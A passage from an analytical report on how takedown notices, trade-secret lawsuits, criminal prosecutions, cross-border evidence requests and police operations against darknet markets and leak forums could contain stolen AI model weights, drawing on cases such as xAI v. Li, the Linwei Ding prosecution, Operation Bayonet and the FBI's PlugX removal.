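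Hugging Face can act quickly when a violation is obvious. On 24 November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a supposed language model whose files would steal passwords and other credentials from anyone who loaded it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That week a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five that hid a Windows trojan. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

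A complaint from a developer that recognises its own weights would be closer to the malware cases. Hugging Face would need to judge only whether the files were stolen, not what the model was designed for. A derivative under a false name would be harder to deal with. Somebody could compress a stolen model, remove its safeguards, call it a version of GLM-5.3, and upload it among thousands of similar models. Users might notice before the host that it was unusually capable.

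### What takedowns can still achieve

A larger removal suggests that takedown notices may be useful, even though copies of LLaMA and the leaked Claude Code stayed available after takedowns. Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, or at most a tenth of those deleted. Others may have moved to less visible places, but most became harder to find, even though models of this kind are usually small and easy to upload again.

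Large language models should be harder to repost because few websites will store a terabyte for a stranger and deliver it to thousands of people for free. BitTorrent doesn't need such a host, but it works only while enough volunteers keep sharing the files. Removing a model from Hugging Face also makes it less convenient to download, since much of the common software can download a model from there by name.

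Takedown notices make a stolen model harder to find. This will deter curious programmers more reliably than somebody planning an attack, who would probably spend an evening looking for a working BitTorrent link. Deterring the programmers still reduces the number of versions that run on cheap hardware, because people who download a model for fun also compress it, remove its safeguards and post the results.

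Takedowns do little while a single thief holds the weights, because there is usually no public address to put in a notice. If the thief keeps a copy in rented cloud storage, the cloud company can delete it, but someone has to find it first. The same problem arises when a small group trades the files through private links. An investigator who has joined the group may also prefer to wait, since a removal would warn its members.

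Notices are most useful in the first hours after a public posting, when one or two hosts may supply most of the downloads and few people are sharing the files through BitTorrent. Meta did not act in those hours in 2023. Anthropic acted within about a day in 2026, but its first notice affected thousands of the wrong repositories. A developer could avoid both problems by preparing the notice, the hashes and a list of emergency contacts at the main hosts before anything leaks.

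## Lawsuits, court orders and criminal trials

A developer that cannot count on copyright can sue under trade-secret law. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers almost any technical information, so weights can qualify even though a computer set them. The owner must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information has economic value because it is secret. A developer that let hundreds of people copy its weights freely could lose its case for that reason alone.

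xAI's *Complaint* (2025), from a suit that Elon Musk's AI company brought against a former engineer, puts model weights first in a list of things the company protects as trade secrets. No American court seems to have ruled on that claim, but it is hard to see a good objection to it while the weights are still secret.

### Emergency orders and the case of Xuechen Li

The quickest civil remedy is usually a temporary restraining order. The developer files a complaint with sworn evidence and argues that it will probably win the case and that money could not repair the harm done before then. A federal judge can grant the order within hours, and without hearing the other side if a warning would defeat the purpose. An order granted that way lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To keep the restrictions in place until trial, the developer has to win a preliminary injunction at a hearing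 where both sides argue.

xAI's suit against Xuechen Li shows how long this takes when a company knows exactly who has its files. The accusation concerns source code, and most of the story is xAI's own account. Li was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers. On 25 July 2025 he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to his personal storage, renaming files and deleting logs to hide it. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

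xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, and demanded the files back that day. Li met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August and, by their account, admitted in writing that he had taken the files. On 18 August he signed an agreement letting xAI search his devices and accounts, so the company held off suing. It then found that he had not supplied the password for the account that mattered most, which he had changed on the day of the demand. xAI sued on 28 August, and Judge Rita Lin granted a restraining order on 2 September.

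The court order came 39 days after the copying. The copying went unnoticed for 17 days, the company spent another 17 on letters and negotiations, and the court took five days, over a holiday weekend. If Li had been sharing the files with a private group that doubled every month, two or three copies would have existed by then, but if he had posted them publicly, the order would have come weeks too late.

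The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, with their passwords. It banned him from using or sharing the files or anything derived from them. In a case about model weights, that ban would cover compressed and retrained versions. The order also barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted.

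The FBI took Li's devices 16 days after xAI discovered the copying and six days before Lin's court order. According to Li's court filings, as described in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. They took three phones, several computers and a flash drive.

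The criminal investigation also complicated the civil case. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, and Li's lawyer raised it at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The court let Li object on that basis to handing over passwords or listing where he had stored the files, and scheduled written arguments for the following week. The developer needs that list most, because it can't delete copies it doesn't know about. Lin saw no Fifth Amendment problem with the bans on using and sharing the files.

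### Whom an order binds

Lin's order applied to Li and to anyone "acting in concert with him". Under federal court rules, an injunction can bind only the people in the lawsuit, those who work for them, and those who knowingly help them, once they have notice of it. Someone who finds stolen weights through a public link and downloads them is not helping the thief and has probably never heard of the order.

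A developer can sue holders it cannot identify as "John Does" and ask the court to order hosting companies to disclose their customers' details. This takes weeks, and a careful thief will have given a false name and paid in cryptocurrency. Holders abroad are harder to reach, because an American court needs a legal connection to a person before it can give them orders, and foreign courts often decline to enforce another country's injunctions. Li was about as easy to sue as a defendant can be, because he lived near San Francisco and had agreed in his employment contract that the local courts could hear disputes.

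### Seizure without notice

The Defend Trade Secrets Act has a stronger measure for people likely to ignore an order. A judge can send federal marshals to seize the property that holds a secret, without warning its owner, in "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must show that:

- an ordinary restraining order would fail because the person would evade or disobey it
- the person has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned
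- the applicant will probably prove the theft and would otherwise suffer immediate, irreparable harm
- this harm outweighs the harm to the person and substantially outweighs any harm to others.

The applicant must also describe what the marshals should take and, as far as it reasonably can, where to find it. The applicant must not have publicised the request and must post money to cover any damage from a wrongful seizure. The court holds a hearing within seven days.

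Judges have granted very few of these seizures. One of the earliest was in New York in 2016, after a former employee of the finance company Mission Capital Advisors avoided an earlier order about client lists he had taken. Most applications fail because the judge thinks a restraining order would be enough. But a restraining order warns the thief, and by the time he has disobeyed it, he has had some time to make another copy.

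The procedure could work well against an employee who has stolen weights on a drive at home, but so could a criminal search warrant. Investigators need probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime, but they don't have to prove that a civil order would fail. A developer with a good case would probably do better to call the FBI on the day it discovers the theft.

### How publication can end the secret

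Trade-secret law is weak against a public leak because the information may stop being a secret. DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, a California case, tested how quickly that can happen. The association licensed the encryption that stopped people from copying films on DVD. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, posted DeCSS, a program that could undo this encryption. It contained information that, according to the association, someone had obtained by breaking a licence agreement.

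Andrew Bunner, a programmer, and many others put copies on their websites. The association sued in late December, and a judge ordered the defendants to take the program down in January 2000, about three and a half months after its release. By then people had spread it around the world, partly in protest at the lawsuit. Some later printed the code on T-shirts.

In 2004 a California appeals court threw out the order against Bunner. It found that the information had probably become so widely known before the order that there was no longer a secret to protect. But the court said that a secret posted online can keep its protection if the posting is obscure or brief enough that the people who could profit from the secret don't learn it.

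That leaves a developer with a few hours or days to argue that its weights are still secret. It could add that very few people have managed to download a terabyte, and that nobody learns anything by looking at the numbers. The other side would answer that the Act's test is whether the information is generally known to people who could profit from it, and that a rival AI company with a fast connection is such a person. After a successful BitTorrent release, the other side would probably win. The original thief would still be liable for the theft, but the developer would have lost its best argument against everyone who downloaded the weights later.

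### Free speech and republication

Someone who republishes stolen weights might also invoke the First Amendment, which limits American courts' power to restrict speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), it protected a radio host who had broadcast a phone call about a matter of public interest, which someone else had recorded illegally.

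A journalist who reported on a stolen model, or quoted some of its answers, could rely on both decisions, but they are much less useful to someone who posts the model's files. In 2003, at an earlier stage of the Bunner case, the California Supreme Court accepted that computer code is a form of speech. But it held that a court could order Bunner to remove a genuine trade secret if he had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly. In the court's view, the technical details of DVD encryption did not contribute to any public debate.

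A federal appeals court in New York went further in 2001, in a copyright case about the same program. It upheld an order that barred Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, from posting DeCSS or linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Model weights express even less to a human reader than program code does, so courts would probably uphold a similar order against someone posting them.

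American courts have also restrained speech because it was dangerous. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The ban held for six months, until a newspaper in the magazine's home city published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. With a dual-use model, the government might well win the constitutional argument and still fail to contain the model, because someone else could post the files.

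### Criminal charges

Three federal laws cover most ways of stealing a model, and two of them concern trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and it carries up to 15 years in prison per count. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10. Both laws also apply to people who knowingly receive or buy a stolen secret, so a prosecutor could use them against the members of a private group.

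The law on trade-secret theft requires intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. An activist who posted a model's weights for free could argue that they intended no such benefit. Prosecutors might reply that everyone who no longer has to pay for the model benefits economically.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes breaking into computers, and it applies more clearly to an outside hacker than to an employee. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The Act might therefore not cover an engineer who steals model weights that their job allows them to open.

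### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented American prosecution for stealing AI technology is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He took designs and software for the data centres in which Google trains its models, but no weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. This got past Google's system for detecting leaks. The method would not work for weights, because a terabyte of data is too much to paste into a notes program.

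Ding founded an AI company in China while still at Google. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000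 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | 21 May 2022 | – | 0 |
| Last upload named in the first indictment | 2 May 2023 | 11 | 11 |
| Indictment | 5 March 2024 | 10 | 21 |
| Conviction | 29 January 2026 | 23 | 44 |
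| Judge overturns the espionage counts | 20 August 2026 | 7 | 51 |
| Sentence | 1 September 2026 | Less than 1 | 51 |

The case was still not over in October 2026, when MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing.

The later delays in those four years and three months hardly affected containment, which depended on the FBI's search of Ding's home in early January 2024, shortly before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. He had downloaded the files to his own computer only the month before. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. If that is right, the authorities got to the files while only he had them, about 19 months after he began taking them. They were in time mainly because he had been slow to use the files.

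### Evidence held abroad

Investigators can rarely work that way when the files or account records are in another country. Traditionally, they use mutual legal assistance, in which a prosecutor sends a request to their own justice ministry, which forwards it to the other country's ministry. Prosecutors there ask a local judge for an order, the hosting company provides the evidence, and it returns through the same channels. The European Commission puts the average time at about ten months. A private group that started with one copy of the model and doubled its number of copies every month would have about 1,000 after ten months.

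Governments have created several faster ways to get data held abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the server is in another country. It also allows agreements that let investigators in the United States and a partner country send orders directly to companies in each other's country. Britain and Australia have such agreements with the United States.

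About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but Russia and China do not. Each member keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day. Investigators can use this network to have data preserved before its owner deletes it, then send a formal request for its contents.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member country send an order for data directly to a service provider's establishment or representative in another, even if the provider is an American or Asian company that does business in the EU. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. For the most sensitive data, such as the contents of an account, authorities in the country where the order is received have a limited right to object.

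The eight-hour deadline may not apply to a typical theft of weights. The regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, whose failure would endanger people. A case would qualify if investigators knew that a group was about to attack a hospital with a stolen model. If they knew only that someone had stolen a model capable of such an attack, a court might find that the threat was not yet imminent.

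All these procedures produce evidence, such as a customer's name, payment details or a copy of the files, but they don't delete the weights. For that, investigators still need the host's cooperation or a separate order from a local court.

### When the holder's government refuses

Mutual legal assistance depends on the other government's consent. Treaties usually let it refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests, and it can also ignore the request. If a state's intelligence service stole the weights, investigators would be asking that same state for help. Neither China nor Russia has an extradition treaty with the United States, and both refuse to extradite their own citizens.

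Prosecutors can still bring charges and wait for the suspect to travel. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. But Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain secrets about aircraft engines, went to Belgium to meet a source in April 2018. Belgian police arrested him, Belgium extradited him that October, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Such arrests make spying riskier for foreign agents but don't recover the stolen files.

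Some lawyers consider this a general weakness of the courts. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that civil and criminal remedies often fall short when the thieves or those who benefit from the theft are overseas. In February 2026, partly for this reason, the US government used sanctions designed for trade-secret theft for the first time.

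### What the courts can do at each stage of spread

Legal action works best while one identifiable person has the weights and lives within the court's reach. Li and Ding both fit that description. Police can then seize the devices under a search warrant, a court can forbid sharing with a restraining order, and the suspect has good reason to cooperate. Even then, the developer can't be certain that it has found every copy. Li, for example, allegedly had several online accounts that he never mentioned.

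The threat of prosecution may also stop some employees from taking the files. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Ding's light sentence therefore matters less than how long he could copy files, which was nearly a year. Checking security logs every day probably deters a developer's staff more than adding five years to a prison sentence would.

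Arresting a thief who has already sold the weights privately may stop further sales without affecting the buyer. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight hacking tools between 2022 and 2025, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). He pleaded guilty in the United States to selling such tools to a Russian broker. American courts could imprison him but not make the broker return the tools.

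A buyer that sells products in the West has more to lose. In 2008 engineers took thousands of confidential files from Motorola's office in Malaysia to Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the courts later reduced. The verdict came 12 years after the theft, but the risk of such a bill may deter a large company from building a product on stolen weights.

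The developer would first have to prove that the company had used them. Beck Reed Riden explains that this is difficult with AI because outsiders can't see what went into a rival's model. xAI also sued OpenAI, which had withdrawn Li's job offer after the accusations. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. She later dismissed an amended version, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

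Copied weights should be easier to recognise than copied code. The developer could put the same questions to its own model and the rival's, look for a distinctive pattern in the answers, and then ask the court to order an inspection of the rival's files. But this test only works if the rival lets outsiders use its model. The developer might never detect a company that ran the stolen weights solely for its own staff.

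Once stolen weights are posted publicly, courts can punish the person responsible and order known websites to remove the files, but they can't reach most of the people who downloaded them. The ban on commercial use also weakens, because the weights may no longer be a trade secret and it is unclear whether copyright covers them. Caution might still keep large companies from using the weights for some time, as it kept Stanford's researchers from releasing Alpaca's weights.

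## Police operations against darknet markets, leak forums and infected computers

A thief who wants to sell stolen weights to strangers has to advertise them, probably on a site whose operators ignore court orders. Police can still find the server, arrest the operators or secretly take over the site. They have often done this to darknet markets, trading sites that people reach through anonymity software. The evidence on these operations comes from sites that sold drugs, stolen databases and cyberattacks, not model weights.

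### Finding a hidden site

Most darknet markets use Tor, software that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Each computer has the addresses of only the ones before and after it, and this hides the locations of both the market's server and its visitors. Takedown notices are useless against these markets because the sender can't tell which company hosts the server.

Police can usually rely on operators' mistakes instead of defeating Tor. Operators reuse an old nickname, leave a test version of the site on the open internet, or pay for hosting in bitcoin, which records every payment in a public ledger. Once police know where the server is, they ask the authorities there to copy it without alerting the operators. The copy may contain messages, payment records and the administrators' logins. Officers also buy goods from the site to prove what it sells.

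The arrests and seizures then have to happen at almost the same time in several countries, since an arrest in one would warn people in the others to wipe their servers. Police also try to catch the operator while he is logged in, because encryption may lock them out once the laptop is closed. In October 2013, the FBI used this approach to arrest Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, the first large darknet market. Finally, the police replace the site's front page with a seizure notice, or keep the site running and watch its users.

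### Operation Bayonet

In the summer of 2017, police closed one large darknet market and used another to catch users who moved there. The larger one, AlphaBay, opened in late 2014 and had more than 200,000 buyers, according to the US Attorney General. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, was a Canadian living in Thailand. AlphaBay's early welcome emails included his personal Hotmail address, and he ran the site under a nickname he had used on other forums since 2008.

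An American court issued a warrant for Cazes on 1 June 2017, and Thailand followed on 30 June. On 5 July Thai police arrested him in Bangkok while Canadian police searched his company in Montreal. At the time of his arrest, he was logged in on an unencrypted laptop to repair a fault that investigators had caused on one of AlphaBay's servers. He died in custody a week later, and Thai police suspected suicide.

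Dutch police had learned of the smaller market, Hansa, in 2016, when security researchers found a development version of the site. Officers began monitoring its server and found old chat logs containing the two administrators' names. The administrators then moved the site, and the police lost it until April 2017, when a bitcoin payment led them to a hosting company in Lithuania. On 20 June German police arrested both administrators, and Dutch officers took over the site and impersonated them.

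The FBI kept quiet about its part in AlphaBay's disappearance, and many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, as the police had planned. Dutch police had altered Hansa to record passwords, save private messages before encrypting them, and keep the location data in sellers' photographs. They also deleted the existing photographs so that sellers would upload them again. They closed Hansa on 20 July after 27 days in full control, according to *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018). By then they had watched about 27,000 illegal transactions and collected some 10,000 addresses of buyers outside the Netherlands. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) describes the two actions as a shift in police strategy.

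Police who took over a site selling stolen weights would face a harder choice about letting sales continue than they do on a drug market, because each buyer of a model can make any number of copies, while one more drug sale adds only one parcel to a large trade. The police could send buyers a damaged file, and buyers might not notice the damage until a long download finished. They could also change a few weights in each buyer's copy, so that they could trace a copy that surfaced later to its buyer. But the buyer would then have a working model, so a government would presumably accept this method only for a model that many people already had.

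### How long sites run before police close them

| Site | Main goods | Opened | Went offline after police action | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | Drugs | February 2011 | October 2013 | 2 years 8 months |
| AlphaBay | Drugs, stolen data | December 2014 | July 2017 | 2 years 7 months |
| RaidForums | Stolen databases | March 2015 | February 2022 | 6 years 11 months |
| Archetyp | Drugs | May 2020 | June 2025 | 5 years 1 month |
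| LeakBase | Stolen databases | June 2021 | March 2026 | 4 years 9 months |

The darknet market Archetyp had around 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, who traded drugs worth at least €250 million, according to *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025). Police and prosecutors from five countries worked together to close it. They seized its servers in the Netherlands and arrested the alleged operator in Spain. German prosecutors charged him 14 months later.

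These lifetimes overstate how long police would need in an emergency, because police have many sites to choose from and may leave one running to gather evidence. They would prioritize a market selling a dangerous model. The Hansa investigation is a better guide. It took about a year from the researchers' tip to the takeover, long enough for one copy to become about 4,000 in a private group that doubled its copies every month.

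### What happens to the trade afterwards

Researchers have measured the effects of darknet market takedowns unusually well because anyone who visits a market can see its sellers, listings and customer reviews. They have studied Operation Onymous the most. In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2.0, Cloud 9, Hydra and other sites, and arrested 17 people.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets for 41 weeks up to and including a police operation that closed three of them, and for 21 weeks afterwards. They estimated sales from customer reviews. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that the police had left alone, and then rose well above their earlier level. Drug prices hardly changed. The data had too many gaps for tests of statistical significance, so the study shows trends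 but can't establish how much of the fall the police caused.

A larger dataset also shows the initial drop. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets and a statistical model that compares the trend before and after an event. The number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous, which involved 17 police forces. It fell by 910 after the closure of Evolution, then the largest market, whose two administrators ran off with customers' money in March 2015.

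Buyers and sellers usually move to a new market within days of a closure. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined 133 million bitcoin transactions involving 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. Twenty-four of the markets had closed: nine after police raids, 12 because the operators stole the money, and three voluntarily. Total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users active on another market was 85% of the number expected without the closure. About two-thirds of users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

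The gap between nine days and nine weeks probably has several causes. ElBahrawy and colleagues averaged many closures of single markets, including small ones, while Onymous simultaneously hit three of the five markets in the other study. ElBahrawy's team also measured the value of trade, not the number of sales. People who moved to a new market had typically traded about ten times as much as those who didn't, so the value could recover while many occasional customers stayed away. For a stolen model, losing the occasional customers would be only a modest success, because governments worry most about the determined buyers.

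The Hansa operation seems to have unsettled sellers more than an ordinary closure. Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked at all 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the next market leader, in July and August 2017. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay, 8% on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% on Hansa alone. The other 40% had no visible history, and their numbers rose just after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. Some were probably old sellers who had given up their names and the cryptographic keys that proved their identity, losing years of good reviews as a result.

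The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Hansa was a small market, so few of its sellers would have turned up elsewhere anyway, and some of the unknown sellers may really have been new. The study also ended about six weeks after Hansa closed. Meanwhile, Dream Market, a rival, nearly doubled its users in the first nine months of 2017, and listings on TradeRoute, another rival, rose from 14,914 to 17,816, according to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*.

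More recent evidence comes from a campaign against booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars. The FBI seized 49 of their web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects using visitor records from the seized sites and millions of attack records. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and all those seized in the second returned, after a median of two. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most, and the second had hardly any effect.

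The booters that returned under new addresses still lost 80–90% of their visitors. British police had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and discussions on underground forums suggested that users felt less safe. The campaign did lasting damage to individual businesses and persuaded some operators to quit, even though the total number of attacks recovered.

Sellers have also become better at moving when a market closes. After police closed Archetyp in June 2025, its sellers reappeared on forums within hours and used cryptographic signatures to show old customers who they were, according to Fares's *An archetypal drug market*. Many went to another market, Abacus, which vanished within weeks, probably with its customers' money. TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* reports that many sellers now skip the markets and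 deal directly through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. Someone selling stolen model weights to a few rich buyers could do the same from the start, leaving police no market to seize.

### Forums that trade stolen data

Forums where hackers trade stolen databases are a closer comparison for stolen model weights, because databases are also files. The best known was RaidForums, which Diogo Santos Coelho, a Portuguese man, started in 2015. It grew to more than 530,000 users. British police arrested Coelho in January 2022 at the request of the United States. Within a week of the site going offline, an American, Conor Fitzpatrick, opened a replacement called BreachForums. Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums* gives the dates of the replacement's early closures and returns.

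| Went offline | What had happened | Returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 | Police arrested RaidForums' founder | 4 March 2022, as BreachForums | 7 days |
| 21 March 2023 | Police arrested Fitzpatrick, and another administrator closed the forum | 12 June 2023 | 83 days |
| 15 May 2024 | US authorities seized its web addresses | 29 May 2024 | 14 days |
| 28 April 2025 | Cause unclear | 4 June 2025 | 37 days |

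The longest break followed the arrest of the person in charge, while the seizure of web addresses in 2024 achieved much less. Dissent (2024), in *Did BreachForums get its domain back*, reports that the forum seemed to have regained control of its address by the next morning. The pattern may be a coincidence, since there are so few cases and the 2022 arrest produced only a week's break.

The June 2025 version of BreachForums lasted five days before its owners put it up for sale for $2,500. French police arrested four people later that month, bringing the number of alleged administrators in custody to five, according to heise online's *Underground forum*. By late July the forum was back under a new owner, who said it had closed in April after police asked for its address to be suspended. *BreachForums the one that went offline in April reappears* (2025) considered this explanation accurate.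 Police seized another of the forum's addresses that October, but by January 2026 there was a newer version, and somebody had leaked the details of 324,000 accounts from it, according to ThaiCERT's *BreachForums Database Leak Exposes Over 324,000 User Accounts* (2026).

BreachForums, where people trade leaked databases, was still active in early December 2026 and competing with a forum called Breached (Fadilpašić, 2026, *BreachForums cybercrime site hacked, attackers leak 711,000 email addresses*). Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* reports that a rival forum had published BreachForums' data, including private messages. Somebody had reportedly copied the data on 11 August, as a new administrator took over (Paganini, 2026, *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*).

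In March 2026 an international operation seized the LeakBase forum. LeakBase had banned the sale of Russian databases, probably to avoid trouble with the Russian authorities, according to The Hacker News' *FBI and Europol Seize LeakBase Forum* (2026). French and Ukrainian police also shut XSS.is, a Russian-language forum with more than 50,000 members that had run for nearly two decades. It has since reopened, but its members trust it less, according to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026).

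Loss of trust could matter a lot in private sales of model weights. A buyer can't tell from a list of files whether they contain the model the seller describes, and the seller doesn't want to hand them over before being paid. XSS.is solved this problem by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrived, a service that allegedly earned the arrested man more than €7 million. Without such a service, strangers have more reason to fear fraud, and some sales won't happen. A seller could partly get around this by letting buyers question the model before paying.

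### Why a sold file is harder to contain than a sold drug

The drug studies make police operations look more effective than they would be against stolen weights. When police seize a kilogram of cocaine, nobody can sell it. A dealer who sells a gram no longer has it, and the customer soon uses it up and has to buy more. Closing a market for nine weeks can therefore prevent nine weeks of sales, even if trade then recovers completely.

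*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) found that the darknet trade survives closures mostly because of its network of buyers, not sellers. Buyers would matter even more in a market for stolen weights, because each sale leaves both the seller and the buyer with a copy that either could sell again and again.

Suppose a private group doubles its copies of the stolen model every month, and a police operation stops all copying for nine weeks but removes no existing copies. At the end of that time, the group has about a quarter of the copies it would otherwise have had. If copying then resumes at its old speed, the group reaches every later total nine weeks later than it otherwise would have. The delay is useful if it gives hospitals and software companies time to protect themselves.

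According to the American indictment of RaidForums' founder, a company acting for a hacked business tried to buy back the business's stolen customer data in 2021. It paid about $50,000 for a sample, then roughly $150,000 for the whole database on condition that the seller destroy his copy. The sellers apparently kept trying to sell it anyway. Journalists identified the business as T-Mobile, the American phone company.

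Police raids on film and software pirates offer the most direct evidence of how policing affects the release of files. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni report that Décary-Hétu examined several large international operations against the hacker groups that release pirated material, and found no significant change afterwards in the number of active groups or the number of files they released. But that trade depended on a steady supply of new films and programs from many groups, while a stolen model might have only one source at first. Arresting that person before the first sale could prevent the model from spreading.

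Police have their best chance to act when the thief advertises the weights. The advertisement reveals the theft, and an undercover officer can reply, ask for a sample and try to trace the payment. The developer can then compare the sample with its own weights. If the thief keeps quiet, police have nothing to investigate on a forum. If the thief has already sold several copies, the forum's records may identify the buyers. Once the weights have been posted publicly for free, closing the forum mainly removes one place to find the link.

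### Deleting files from other people's computers

American courts have sometimes let the FBI go further and delete files from private computers over the internet. The FBI did this in 2021 after hackers, including a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese government, exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email servers. The hackers had left web shells on many of these servers, small files that let them return and run commands on them.

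Microsoft announced the flaws and released patches on 2 March 2021. The patches closed the original way in but did not remove existing web shells, and hundreds remained on American servers at the end of the month. On 9 April a federal judge in Texas approved a warrant to remove them. The FBI connected to each web shell with the hackers' password, copied it as evidence, and ordered the server to delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft's announcement. The FBI had not patched the flaws or removed any other malicious software.

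A larger operation removed PlugX, a spying program, from 4,258 American computers. According to the Justice Department, a group working for the Chinese government had used this version since at least 2014. Infected computers regularly contacted an internet address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of that address for $7, and later found that the program had a command to delete itself. French authorities started sending the command to infected computers in July 2024.

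The FBI tested the command to make sure it deleted only PlugX, and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025, so the American part took about five months. The whole effort took about 16 months from the day Sekoia gained control of the address. The FBI notified the computers' owners through their internet providers. Most owners had probably never known their computers were infected.

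### Why stolen weights would be harder to delete

Both operations worked because the hackers had already built a way into the computers, and the FBI could use it. Web shells are built to accept commands from outside, and PlugX requested them. A file of model weights is a list of numbers with no program in it that could report its location or run a command, so the FBI would first have to find the holder's computer and then break into it.

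The FBI has hacked the computers of people who used Tor to hide their internet addresses. In early 2015 it ran Playpen, a site for sharing images of child abuse, for about two weeks, and sent visitors' computers a program that reported their real addresses. It collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries. To use this method against people who download stolen weights, the police would need to control a site those people visit and find an unpatched flaw in their software. Someone able to run a large model may also be careful enough to download it on a separate machine.

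The owners of computers infected with PlugX had no reason to restore it after the FBI deleted it, but the holder of a stolen model wants to keep it. Someone who had paid for stolen weights would probably have a second copy, and after the deletion they would know to disconnect it from the internet. Remote commands cannot delete a copy on an offline drive.

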